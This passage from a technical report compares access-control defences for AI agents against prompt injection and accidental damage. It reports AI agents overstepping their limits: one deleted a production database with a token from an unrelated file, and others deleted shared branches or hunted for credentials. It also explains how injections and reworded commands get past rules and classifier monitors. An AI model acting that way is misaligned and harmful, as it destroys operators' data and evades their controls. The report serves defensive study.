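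Researchers disagree about how Progent affects utility. Shi and colleagues plot the scores in charts and describe utility as maintained on AgentDojo and comparable to the undefended agent on ASB. Betser and colleagues, who built a competing defence, see "a clear utility degradation" in Progent's AgentDojo results. They took those results from a version of the Progent paper available by January 2026 and did not run the system themselves. Both teams have a stake in the answer, and running both systems on the same models would be more informative than either team's interpretation.

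The headline results also come from a setting in which Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's verdict then makes no difference to what the agent can do. The 1.0% is therefore evidence that gpt-4o writes good policies and that checking calls against them works, but it is not a test of monotonic confinement. Shi and colleagues compared four approver settings on AgentDojo:

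| Setting | Treatment of policy changes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Updates disabled | The initial policy stays in force for the whole task | 2.5% |
| Auto-deny | Progent applies narrowings and refuses expansions | Slightly below auto-approve |
| Auto-approve | Progent applies every change | 1.0% |
| Manual approval | A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from the initial policy. Shi and colleagues attribute this to AgentDojo, where the user's request makes the goal clear in many tasks. An agent that mostly gets vaguer requests, like "triage these tickets", would depend much more on the updates. The 0% for manual approval is a best case, because the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would always reject a malicious address.

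Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval, but the share of tasks with an approval request could be higher. If a task involved five updates and each had an independent 6% chance of being an expansion, the user would get at least one request in about 27% of tasks. The researchers also used a generic policy to allow non-sensitive, read-only tools in advance, so the agent could read more without an expansion. A company that also wanted to limit reading would probably see more requests, and people who see many requests tend to approve them by reflex.

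Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at the policy updates, again with automatic approval. One injected an instruction to allow all tools if the model was updating the policy. Another added a reminder to permit whatever the attack needed. The third used AgentVigil, an automated method for finding effective injections. All three raised attack success only marginally.

This is encouraging, but a harder test is possible. Some of the most effective injections in Mellafe Zuvic's tests presented the unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. A legitimate policy expansion looks the same, so this wording would be a good way to attack the model that writes Progent's updates.

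Progent also worked reasonably well with other models. The attack success rate stayed below 5% with every model the team tried for writing the policies. For Claude Sonnet 4, which resists injections better than gpt-4o, adding Progent cut the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

Developers can add Progent to the frameworks from the previous section without rewriting them. It comes as middleware for LangChain and as an agent wrapper for the OpenAI Agents SDK. To test these versions, the team moved AgentDojo's tools onto MCP servers that real frameworks can call. The attack success rate fell to around 1% in both frameworks and in OpenHands, a coding agent.

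For OpenHands, the user instead points the agent's model and MCP connections at a Progent proxy. This requires no change to the agent's code, but it misses built-in tools that don't go through MCP. The library version can cover those tools with a few lines of added code.

### Who may write the rules

Mellafe Zuvic's ban on policies written by a model excludes Progent on principle. The objection is that such policies are circular, because an injection that corrupts a tool call could also corrupt the rule meant to block it.

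Progent's defence is that the initial draft comes from trusted input and that later expansions need approval. This answers the objection better for some rules than for others. No injection can reach the initial draft if the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, although the model, like an operator, may still write a careless rule. Narrowings are more exposed, as the refund to the attacker's account showed. For expansions, approval prevents the model from widening its own permissions, provided that a person examines the request. If Progent approves every expansion automatically, only the model's own resistance to the injection protects the user.

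The two designs differ most when a task's requirements become clear only partway through. Suppose a shop employee types "handle the next ticket". The customer may want a refund, a replacement or just a delivery date, and the agent can't tell which until it reads the ticket.

Under ScopeGate, the operator has to list the refund and replacement tools in advance. The 900-dollar refund fails as before, because trusted code supplies the account and the price. But the agent is authorized to issue refunds even when the customer only wants a delivery date. If a ticket requires an action the operator didn't foresee, such as a claim against the courier, the agent has to hand the ticket to a person, because the policy can't change during the conversation.

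Under Progent, the initial policy might allow the agent only to read the ticket and the order. An agent handling a delivery question would never get permission to issue refunds. If the ticket calls for a refund, the model proposes a rule allowing it, and the solver flags the rule as an expansion of the policy. The employee then sees a request to send 120 dollars to the customer's account or, if the injection worked, 900 dollars to another account. The fraudulent refund goes through only if the employee approves it without checking the order. If the system automatically denies expansions, the attack fails, but honest customers don't get their refunds either.

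ScopeGate's approach looks better for refunds, because the right account and price are already in a database, and code can look them up without the mistakes a tired person might make. The to-do list is different because no operator could know in advance what Alice will put on it. The agent can do that job only if someone or something extends its permissions after the task begins.

Progent's generic policies can combine the two. The shop could write a fixed rule that forbids any refund above the order's price or to an account other than the one that paid, and let the model write narrower rules within that limit. Even if the model's draft were corrupted, the agent could then do no more than the shop's own rule allows. This would still break Mellafe Zuvic's rule as written, but it seems to serve the rule's purpose. However, somebody must write the fixed rules, which is the work that Progent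 is meant to save.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes another compromise, a system for coding agents called CapScope. A model predicts what the task will require before any repository text or tool output is available. The host program validates this prediction and turns it into a ceiling for the whole task. Injected text therefore can't influence the ceiling, but any need the model failed to predict would fall outside it.

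### MiniScope, AgenTRIM and PAuth

Other researchers have looked for ways to fit permissions to a task without a model that writes and revises general rules. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate the permissions from OAuth scopes. AgenTRIM, from Fujitsu's research laboratories, limits the tools available at each step. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, present PAuth, in which each service works out for itself which calls the user's task implies. Each team evaluated its own system, and the tests differ too much for a ranking:

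| System | Source of the permissions | Check on argument values | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | The agent's plan, matched to OAuth scopes | None within a scope | 1–6% more latency; users had to confirm 18–60% of simulated Gmail requests |
| AgenTRIM | The tools that the agent proposes at each step | A model's judgement, for risky tools | About 1.85 times the latency and twice the cost of the undefended agent |
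| PAuth | Each service's translation of the user's task | Exact match with the expected call | 100 of 100 fully specified tasks ran without extra approval; all 634 off-task calls triggered a request for approval |

**MiniScope** uses the services' public documentation to arrange their scopes in a hierarchy, with a scope above another if it permits all the same operations and more. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. A solver then chooses the scopes that cover the plan at the lowest total cost:

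minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations that the scope permits. Every call in the plan must have at least one selected scope that covers it. The user can grant the selected scopes once, for the session or permanently.

In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorized through more than one branch of the hierarchy, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the smallest overall set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether there is only one best solution. If there are several, "least privilege" depends partly on how the designer compares sets of scopes.

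Zhu and colleagues criticise model-written policies because nothing guarantees that a model will follow an instruction to apply least privilege. When they asked models to choose the scopes instead, proprietary models chose the best set in 70–83% of cases and open-source models in 20–34%. They also examined connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more access than they needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that covered 50 operations when its advertised functions needed 32. These findings date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

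MiniScope's weakness is that it can't set limits within a scope. Once the user has granted a scope for refunds, MiniScope allows a refund of 900 dollars as well as one of 120. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within a granted scope from the protection they promise, and suggest finer checks as an extension.

Before deployment, **AgenTRIM** finds the agent's tools in the code, runs them to confirm what they do, and labels those that change something as high-risk. During a task, an agent that proposes only low-risk calls keeps access to every low-risk tool. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets access to only those tools. If it proposes both, the high-risk calls must wait for a later step.

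A model then judges each high-risk call against a short summary of the task's progress. Betser and colleagues report the lowest attack success on AgentDojo compared with the benchmark's own defences, and higher utility than the undefended agent. But another model writes the summary partly from tool outputs, so injected text might still influence the judge. The outcome of the 900-dollar refund would depend on a model's judgment, whereas Progent and ScopeGate use ordinary code for the final check.

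**PAuth** is the most exact of the three. The user signs the text of the task, and each service uses its own model to translate that text into code. A fixed procedure then derives from the code the calls that the service should expect. For the task "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account", Chase expects one transfer to Citi for a quarter of the balance. When the agent looks up the balance, Citi returns it with a digital signature, and the agent passes the signed value to Chase. If the balance is 400 dollars, Chase accepts a payment of 100 dollars, but the user is asked about a payment of 101 dollars.

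The translating model has no access to outside content, so an injected instruction can't reach it. But every participating service needs a language model and must receive the task's text. Sharma and colleagues report that translation costs between 0.2 and 3.8 US cents per task. They also assume that the user reviews each task carefully before signing it.

PAuth could stop the 900-dollar refund if the employee wrote "refund order 4417 in full to the account that paid". The payment service would compare the refund with the price in the order record, and 900 dollars would not match. If the employee wrote only "handle the next ticket", PAuth would have no refund details to check against. Sharma and colleagues found this problem in AgentDojo, where some tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Of the 100 tasks in their original wording, 71 ran without extra approval.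 The other 29 left out details or pointed to them elsewhere, so PAuth had to ask the user. An agent can instead look up the missing details and submit a complete version of the task. The user must then check and sign that version, including any details from a file an attacker could have edited.

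## Coding agents with a command line: permission prompts, sandboxes and stray credentials

The access checks described so far suit tools with a narrow purpose, such as a refund tool that takes an order number, an amount and an account. A coding agent also has a command line, which runs any command a developer could type. It often works on a developer's machine, where files may contain passwords and tokens for other systems.

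### A token for web domains deletes a database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, dates the deletion to 24 April.

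The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. Without being asked, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single delete request to Railway's API. The volume held the production data. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to be gone too. The next day, car-rental firms had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings. PocketOS used a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data.

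Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace, a single project or one environment within a project, though its process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane, who writes that Railway has no narrower tokens, is still partly right, because none of these ordinary tokens is limited to one kind of operation. A token for staging alone would have prevented the deletion, but PocketOS presumably needed to manage domains in production, and a production token would probably still have allowed it.

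Written instructions didn't prevent the deletion either. Afterwards the agent listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive or irreversible git commands that the user hadn't requested. (Git is the standard program for tracking versions of code.) A model's later explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. But the rule applied to git commands, and the agent deleted the volume with *curl*, a program that sends web requests.

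Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a less serious case from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked some by a pattern in their names and deleted them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

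| | PocketOS | Anthropic's branches |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | A Railway token from an unrelated file | Not named, but it could change the shared repository |
| What it permitted | Everything in the Railway account | Deleting branches on the server |
| What the task needed | Work in staging | Perhaps only deleting local copies |
| A limit that would have stopped the damage | A token for domain changes only, or for staging only | A credential that can't delete branches on the server |

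Neither case involved an attacker. The same log includes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change a production database. An agent that tries to work around a missing permission will tend to find any credentials it can reach.

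### One tool that can do almost anything

Capability gating works for the shop's refund tool because the tool does only one thing. A shell is also a single tool, but the text passed to it can start any program on the machine. Removing the shell would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, but it would also have left the agent unable to run tests or build the software.

A rule that matches the text of a command can miss the same command written another way. Progent's conditions on arguments and the rules in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can both match commands by their text. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that matches *curl* requests to GitHub addresses beginning with "http". It misses the request if the address begins with "https", if an option comes before the address, or if the command stores the address in a variable first. A rule against *git push*, which sends code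 to a server, also misses *git -C . push*, which does the same thing.

If a rule that forbids a command misses a variant, the variant may run, whereas the same gap in a rule that permits a command only causes an unnecessary prompt. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for listing what is permitted rather than what is prohibited. Even a permission can be much too broad, though. A rule that allows Python allows whatever the agent writes in Python, and the command may show only the name of a script.

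Agents that operate a web browser pose a similar problem because they act through clicks and keystrokes, and a click at a given point on the screen might open a menu or delete a project. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in the comment box but do nothing else in the user's account, and a rule about clicks can't express that limit.

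Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a research system that checks the web requests the browser sends. For example, posting a comment on GitLab sends its server a recognisable request, whatever the agent clicked. The system needs each website's developers to explain what its requests mean, and someone still has to turn the agent's task into rules about requests.

### Deny, ask and allow

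Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. A deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule prompts the user for approval, and an allow rule lets the call run without a prompt. Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific. If one rule denies every command for Amazon's cloud and another allows a command that lists files there, Claude Code still blocks the file listing.

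A deny rule for a whole tool removes the tool from the model's input. For shell commands, Claude Code also catches some simple rewordings that would otherwise get past a rule. When a line chains several commands, every part needs permission, and one forbidden part blocks the whole line. Claude Code ignores certain harmless prefixes, such as one that sets a time limit. If it can't fully parse a command, it asks for approval rather than treating the command as read-only. Anthropic still warns that a rule of this kind "isn't a security boundary around the program".

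Ordinary code enforces these rules. Instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md, a file where developers keep guidance for a project, influence what the model attempts but don't change what Claude Code allows. The rule that the PocketOS agent recited was also only an instruction to the model.

Companies can distribute *managed settings*, whose permission rules override those of users and projects. An administrator can forbid a command for everyone, turn off the mode that skips permission prompts, or make the company's rules the only ones that apply. On a machine without managed settings or a company login, a type of plugin called a mod can approve a call that a user's deny rule would block.

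A project can include its own permission rules, which is risky when the project comes from a stranger. Claude Code applies a project's deny and ask rules immediately, but applies the allow rules only after the user agrees to trust the folder. Progent handles changes to its policies similarly.

### How well people review commands

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before running most shell commands that could change something and that no rule covers. Users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's March post, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe and wanted.

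In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once testers had answered 50 or more prompts.

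These testers weren't protecting their own work, and a developer with a real database at stake might read more carefully. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic reviewer that did much better in the same study. But neither point easily explains the decline within sessions, which is what one would expect if people stop reading prompts after answering many similar ones, a pattern called approval fatigue.

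Users also write rules that suppress the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for the shell. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips all prompts.

People do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, although many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones but interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting helps if the user notices the problem in time, which is unlikely when a deletion takes nine seconds.

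Human approval therefore looks like a poor safeguard if every command needs it, but more promising if only a few serious actions do. Crane argues that a destructive operation should require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a reply to a text message. A person who gets one such message a month has a reason to read it. Even so, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands early in their sessions, so seeing only a few prompts doesn't guarantee attention.

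### A classifier in place of the user

Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions in *auto mode*, in which a classifier, a second language model, reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic, a proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the deny, ask and allow rules. It ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the review.
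2. It lets most read-only actions and edits to files in the project go ahead.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, which allows or blocks the action.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent gets a reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the agent's actions. In the design that Anthropic described in March, it doesn't receive the results of tool calls or the agent's explanations. Injected text in a web page therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. But the classifier also can't trace where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made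 it up.

Anthropic has published several measurements of how many dangerous actions get through. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built the attacks in the last row:

| Test | Number of cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted (March) | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data out (March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of testers (August) | 1,053 | 11% |
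| Apollo's artificial attacks, after improvements (August) | Not given | 7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to PocketOS because it comes from agents that were trying to help. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to code) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the history on the server. In the same tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

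For routine commands, a tired human reviewer adds very little to the classifier's protection. In the August study, the classifier blocked 89% of the commands that the vendor showed testers. The testers stopped only 6 commands that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%.

Two other results that favor auto mode need more caution. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tried 720 prompt injections against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded when the models ran without auto mode, so the classifier had very few attacks to stop that would otherwise have succeeded. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users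 chose their own mode, however, and some may have picked manual approval for riskier work.

The classifier's current rules would probably have caught the PocketOS deletion. By default, they block the agent from deleting a data store that it didn't create and the user didn't name. The agent's search for a token would be harder to catch, since most file reads skip the classifier. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production themselves, and that anyone who needs a hard guarantee write a deny rule. A user can also tell the agent "don't push", and the classifier will treat this as a limit, but the limit can disappear if Claude Code later shortens a long conversation.

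### Limits that the operating system enforces

A sandbox restricts what a command can reach while it runs, however the agent worded it. Claude Code's sandbox uses security features of macOS and Linux to confine shell commands and any programs they start. A Python script that tries to write to a forbidden folder fails just as a direct command would.

A command in the sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays its requests. The proxy checks the server's name against a list of allowed hosts, which is empty at first.

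Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, because commands inside the boundary can run without approval. The protection depends a good deal on configuration. Anthropic documents these defaults and the stricter settings that a company can impose:

| Matter | Default | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the sandbox | Off | On for everyone |
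| Writing files | Only in the project, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | Further paths off limits |
| Reading files | Nearly the whole computer, including credential files | Home folder and other user files off limits outside the project |
| New hosts | The user or the classifier decides | Only hosts on the company's list |
| A sandbox that can't start | Commands run without it | Claude Code refuses to start |
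| A command that fails in the sandbox | The agent may retry it outside, usually after approval | No retries outside |

By default, if a component the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code runs the command without the sandbox. This is convenient for someone trying out the feature but wrong for a company that relies on it. The sandbox also doesn't cover the agent's own file tools, which follow the permission rules instead, or MCP servers on the developer's machine, which run with the user's full access.

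The sandbox blocks changes to Claude Code's settings files inside the project folder, because a command could otherwise edit them to increase the access allowed in later runs. Microsoft's engineers ran into the same problem with Azure SRE Agent.

The sandbox might not have protected PocketOS. Under the default settings, a command could have read the token from the unrelated file. The request to Railway would then have needed approval if the host was new, but a developer who deploys software on Railway may well have approved it already. The proxy's list contains only server names, so it can't restrict which operations a command requests from an approved server.

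### Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

The more direct remedy is to keep the token away from the agent. Anthropic argues in its post on containment that credentials can't be stolen from the sandbox if they never enter it, whether the threat is a careless user, an overeager model or an attacker. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store. The virtual machine where it runs code gets only a narrower token for that session, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's own login.

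Developers often need the agent to use a credential, though, for example to download private code. Claude Code can do this by *masking* it:

1. The user or administrator marks a credential as masked and lists the hosts that may receive it.
2. Commands in the sandbox get a placeholder in place of the real value.
3. A command sends a request with the placeholder in it.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, checks the destination, swaps in the real credential and sends the request on.

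Masking lets a command log in while holding only a placeholder for the credential. If the command prints the placeholder or sends it to an attacker's server, the real credential stays safe. Masking requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, a feature Anthropic still calls experimental. The proxy also has to re-sign requests to Amazon's cloud, because they carry a signature computed with the secret key.

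A project's own settings can't turn masking on, since that would let a stranger's project choose where the real credential goes, though they can block access to a credential because blocking only adds a restriction.

Masking protects only the credentials someone has listed, and Claude Code has no built-in list. At PocketOS, the token was in a file unrelated to the task, the kind of file people forget. Blocking reads everywhere except the project would cover forgotten files elsewhere on the machine, but not a token inside the project. Railway now offers agents an MCP server that uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk. Abdelwahab argues that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that claim is too strong if the agent also has a shell and an old token remains in a file.

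Masking also doesn't limit what a credential permits. Suppose PocketOS had masked its Railway token and allowed the proxy to send it to Railway. The agent could have put the placeholder in its delete request. The proxy, acting as a confused deputy, would have replaced the placeholder with the real token, and Railway would have deleted the volume.

To stop this, the proxy would have to check the operation as well as the destination. Railway's API receives domain changes and volume deletions at the same address, and only the body of the request shows which is which. Claude Code lets a company substitute its own proxy, which could read the body and refuse deletions, but the company would then have to write such rules for each service its agents use and filter hosts itself. Railway can protect all its customers by changing the API. Its website already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, and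 after the incident Railway extended the same delay to deletions made through the API.

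## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: company rules enforced at a central gateway

A company that wants to stop Claude Code from deleting a volume at Railway has to run its own proxy and write rules for Railway's API. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway that does much of this work for agents that call tools over MCP, as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for building and running agents. A company connects its tools to the gateway and routes its agents' tool calls through it. A feature called Policy checks each call against the company's rules and refuses any call that no rule permits. Policy became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

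AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* concedes that checks in an agent's or tool's own code are fairly robust, but argues that they become hard to audit when spread across many tools and services. Nearly all the published evidence about Policy comes from AWS, which sells it.

### How a tool call becomes a Cedar request

Companies write the rules in Cedar, an open-source authorization language. AWS developed it and has since contributed it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body that hosts shared software projects. Every Cedar request has four parts, and AWS's *Policy Overview* shows how the gateway fills them in for a 450-dollar refund:

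| Part | Meaning | Value for the refund | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who is making the request | user-123 | Signed token |
| Action | Which operation | The refund tool | Tool call |
| Resource | What the request is directed at | The gateway | The gateway itself |
| Context | Details that conditions can test | Order 12345, 450 dollars | Arguments of the tool call |

The signed token is a list of statements about the user, called claims, with a digital signature from the identity provider. The gateway attaches claims such as the username and role to the principal, so rules can test them too.

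In this design the resource is the gateway, not the order or the bank account, so a rule about a particular order has to rely on the arguments of the tool call.

### Permit, forbid and the refund rules

A Cedar rule starts with *permit* or *forbid* and states which principals, actions and resources it covers. It can add a *when* clause, which must be true for the rule to apply, and an *unless* clause, which must be false. AWS illustrates this with two refund rules. For the shop, they would look roughly like this:

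```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.system.now > context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d")) };
```

The first permits refunds under 500 dollars. The second forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. Cedar combines them as follows:

1. If any forbid rule matches, the gateway refuses the call.
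2. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, the call goes ahead.
3. If no rule matches, the gateway refuses the call.

In Cedar, a security team can add a forbid rule that no other team's permit rule can override, regardless of their order. Order matters in TanStack AI, where a team could bypass the company's check by placing its own middleware first.

Suppose the order in the shop's example is a week old unless the table states otherwise:

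| Refund call | Permit rule matches? | Forbid rule matches? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 dollars to the paying account | Yes | No | Paid |
| 900 dollars to another account | No | No | Refused |
| 450 dollars on an order 120 days old | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| 450 dollars to another account | Yes | No | Paid |
| Ten refunds of 450 dollars to another account | Yes, each time | No | 4,500 dollars paid |

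The rules stop the original attack, but an attacker who lowers the refund from 900 to 450 dollars still gets paid. Neither rule restricts the account, and the 500-dollar limit is fixed regardless of the order's 120-dollar price. The ten refunds pass because Cedar evaluates each request separately, without taking earlier ones into account.

### Facts from the token and values from the model

The model can't alter a claim in the token without invalidating the signature, but an injection can influence the arguments the model supplies. AWS gives the example of a bulk discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from the token and the quantity from the tool call. Hidden text might make the model request a discount on 50 items, but it can't change the customer's tier.

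AWS argues that Cedar still protects the company from bad arguments, because the gateway refuses values outside the permitted range. This holds for the refund amount, since the payment service pays out the number Cedar checked. But an argument that states a fact can be false and still fall within the range. For example, the 90-day rule takes the order date from the tool call. If an injection makes the model give yesterday's date for an order from last year, the forbid rule doesn't match, and the refund goes through unless the refund tool checks the date itself.

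AWS mentions the risk that one customer's data could appear in another customer's session. Claims can also prevent this, but only if the token identifies the customer. A rule can then require the customer number in the call to match the one in the token. In AWS's walkthrough, the token belongs to a user called "refund-agent" and doesn't identify the customer whose complaint the agent is handling.

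### From plain English to a checked rule

Administrators can write Cedar themselves or describe a rule in English. AWS describes the second route as a loop between a language model and two checking programs:

1. The administrator describes which tools the agent can call and under what conditions.
2. A language model translates the description into Cedar.
3. A validator compares the draft with a schema, a list of the available tools and their arguments that AWS generates from the tools' MCP descriptions. This catches a rule that refers to a tool or argument that doesn't exist.
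4. A program called Cedar Analysis turns each rule into a mathematical formula and looks for logical errors.
5. Any errors go back to guide a correction.

The validator matters for security because Cedar skips any rule that causes an error during evaluation. Skipping a permit rule leads to a refusal, but skipping a forbid rule can allow a request that the rule was meant to block.

When an administrator attaches rules to a gateway, Cedar Analysis examines the whole set together and blocks the operation if it finds an error. It can also compare an old set with a new one. AWS gives an example of each kind of problem:

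| Problem | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Permit refunds if the customer's tier is gold and also platinum | The rule never permits anything |
| Rule that allows everything | Permit discounts on orders of at least 100 items, or of fewer than 100 | Every order qualifies |
| Conflict | Permit gold customers' refunds under 100 dollars, but forbid those under 500 | The ban cancels the permission |
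| Wider access | Narrow a ban on limited-edition discounts to orders of more than 200 items | An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount |

The last one is easy to miss in review because the edit adds a condition, which makes it look stricter. Progent's solver makes the same comparison between old and new policies while the agent is working, whereas AWS offers it to the person editing the rules.

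Such comparisons are possible because Cedar has no loops and no stored state. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) lists "decidable policy comparison" among NVIDIA's reasons for adopting Cedar in its sandbox for agents. The term means that a program can always determine which policy allows more.

AWS says the loop makes the generated rules significantly more accurate, but gives no figures. An engineer at Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, tried the preview in December 2025. In Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the engineer calls writing rules in plain language convenient for first drafts but is unsure how much it can handle.

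Neither check can establish that a rule expresses what the administrator meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but its rule permits only amounts below $500, so the gateway would refuse a legitimate refund of exactly $500. The rule would still pass both checks because it uses real tools and arguments, contradicts nothing, and neither allows nor blocks everything. A rule that mistakenly allowed refunds of up to $5,000 would pass for the same reasons.

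A better way to find such mistakes is to run the rules on real traffic in log-only mode, where the gateway records what it would have decided but blocks nothing. Staff can then look for unexpected decisions before relying on the rules. AWS recommends starting in this mode, though the gateway offers no protection until somebody switches enforcement on.

### Hiding tools that the agent may never use

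The gateway also uses the rules to shorten the list of tools that an agent receives. Cedar can evaluate a rule when some values are still missing, so the gateway can check whether any arguments could make a call to a tool acceptable. If none could, the gateway leaves the tool off the list.

The shop's refund tool stays on the list because the rules permit some refunds. AWS warns in *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* that the gateway may therefore refuse a particular call to a listed tool. When it does, the agent gets an error message stating that policy blocked the call, and can try something else.

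A model can still try to call a hidden tool if it guesses the name or an attacker puts the name in a ticket. AWS therefore slightly overstates the benefit when it claims that hiding a tool eliminates a class of risk because a model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know about. The gateway would refuse the call anyway, so hiding is a useful addition to the gateway's check and never has to replace it. A shorter list also gives the model fewer wrong tools to choose from.

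### Interceptors: looking up what the rules need

Cedar can't query a database, so it can't find out which account paid for order 4417. Custom code can do this before the rules run. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes *interceptors*, small programs that the gateway runs before or after a tool call. For the shop, one could work like this:

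1. A call arrives for 450 dollars on order 4417, payable to another account.
2. The interceptor looks up the order and finds its price, its date and the account that paid.
3. It adds these to the arguments, overwriting any values that the model supplied under the same names.
4. Cedar applies rules that forbid a refund above the price, to a different account or on an order more than 90 days old.

The gateway would now refuse the 450-dollar refund for two reasons, and a false date from the model would have no effect. But as with ScopeGate, much of the protection comes from code that the shop must write and maintain. AWS says Cedar adds less than a millisecond of delay, while an interceptor adds its own start-up and running time. An administrator can change a Cedar rule immediately, but must redeploy an interceptor to change its code.

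The combination can easily fail open, as AWS's own example shows. An insurance company wants to keep users in the European Union from seeing individual claim records. The interceptor looks up each user's region, and a Cedar rule denies access to those in the EU. A user missing from the lookup table gets the region "UNKNOWN", so a ban that applies only to the EU wouldn't cover them. The example also starts from a rule that permits every tool, with bans as exceptions. This gives up most of the benefit of default denial, since any tool the company adds later is open to all authenticated users until somebody forbids it.

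An interceptor that runs after the tool can filter the response before it reaches the agent.

### Guardrails: a classifier's score inside a rule

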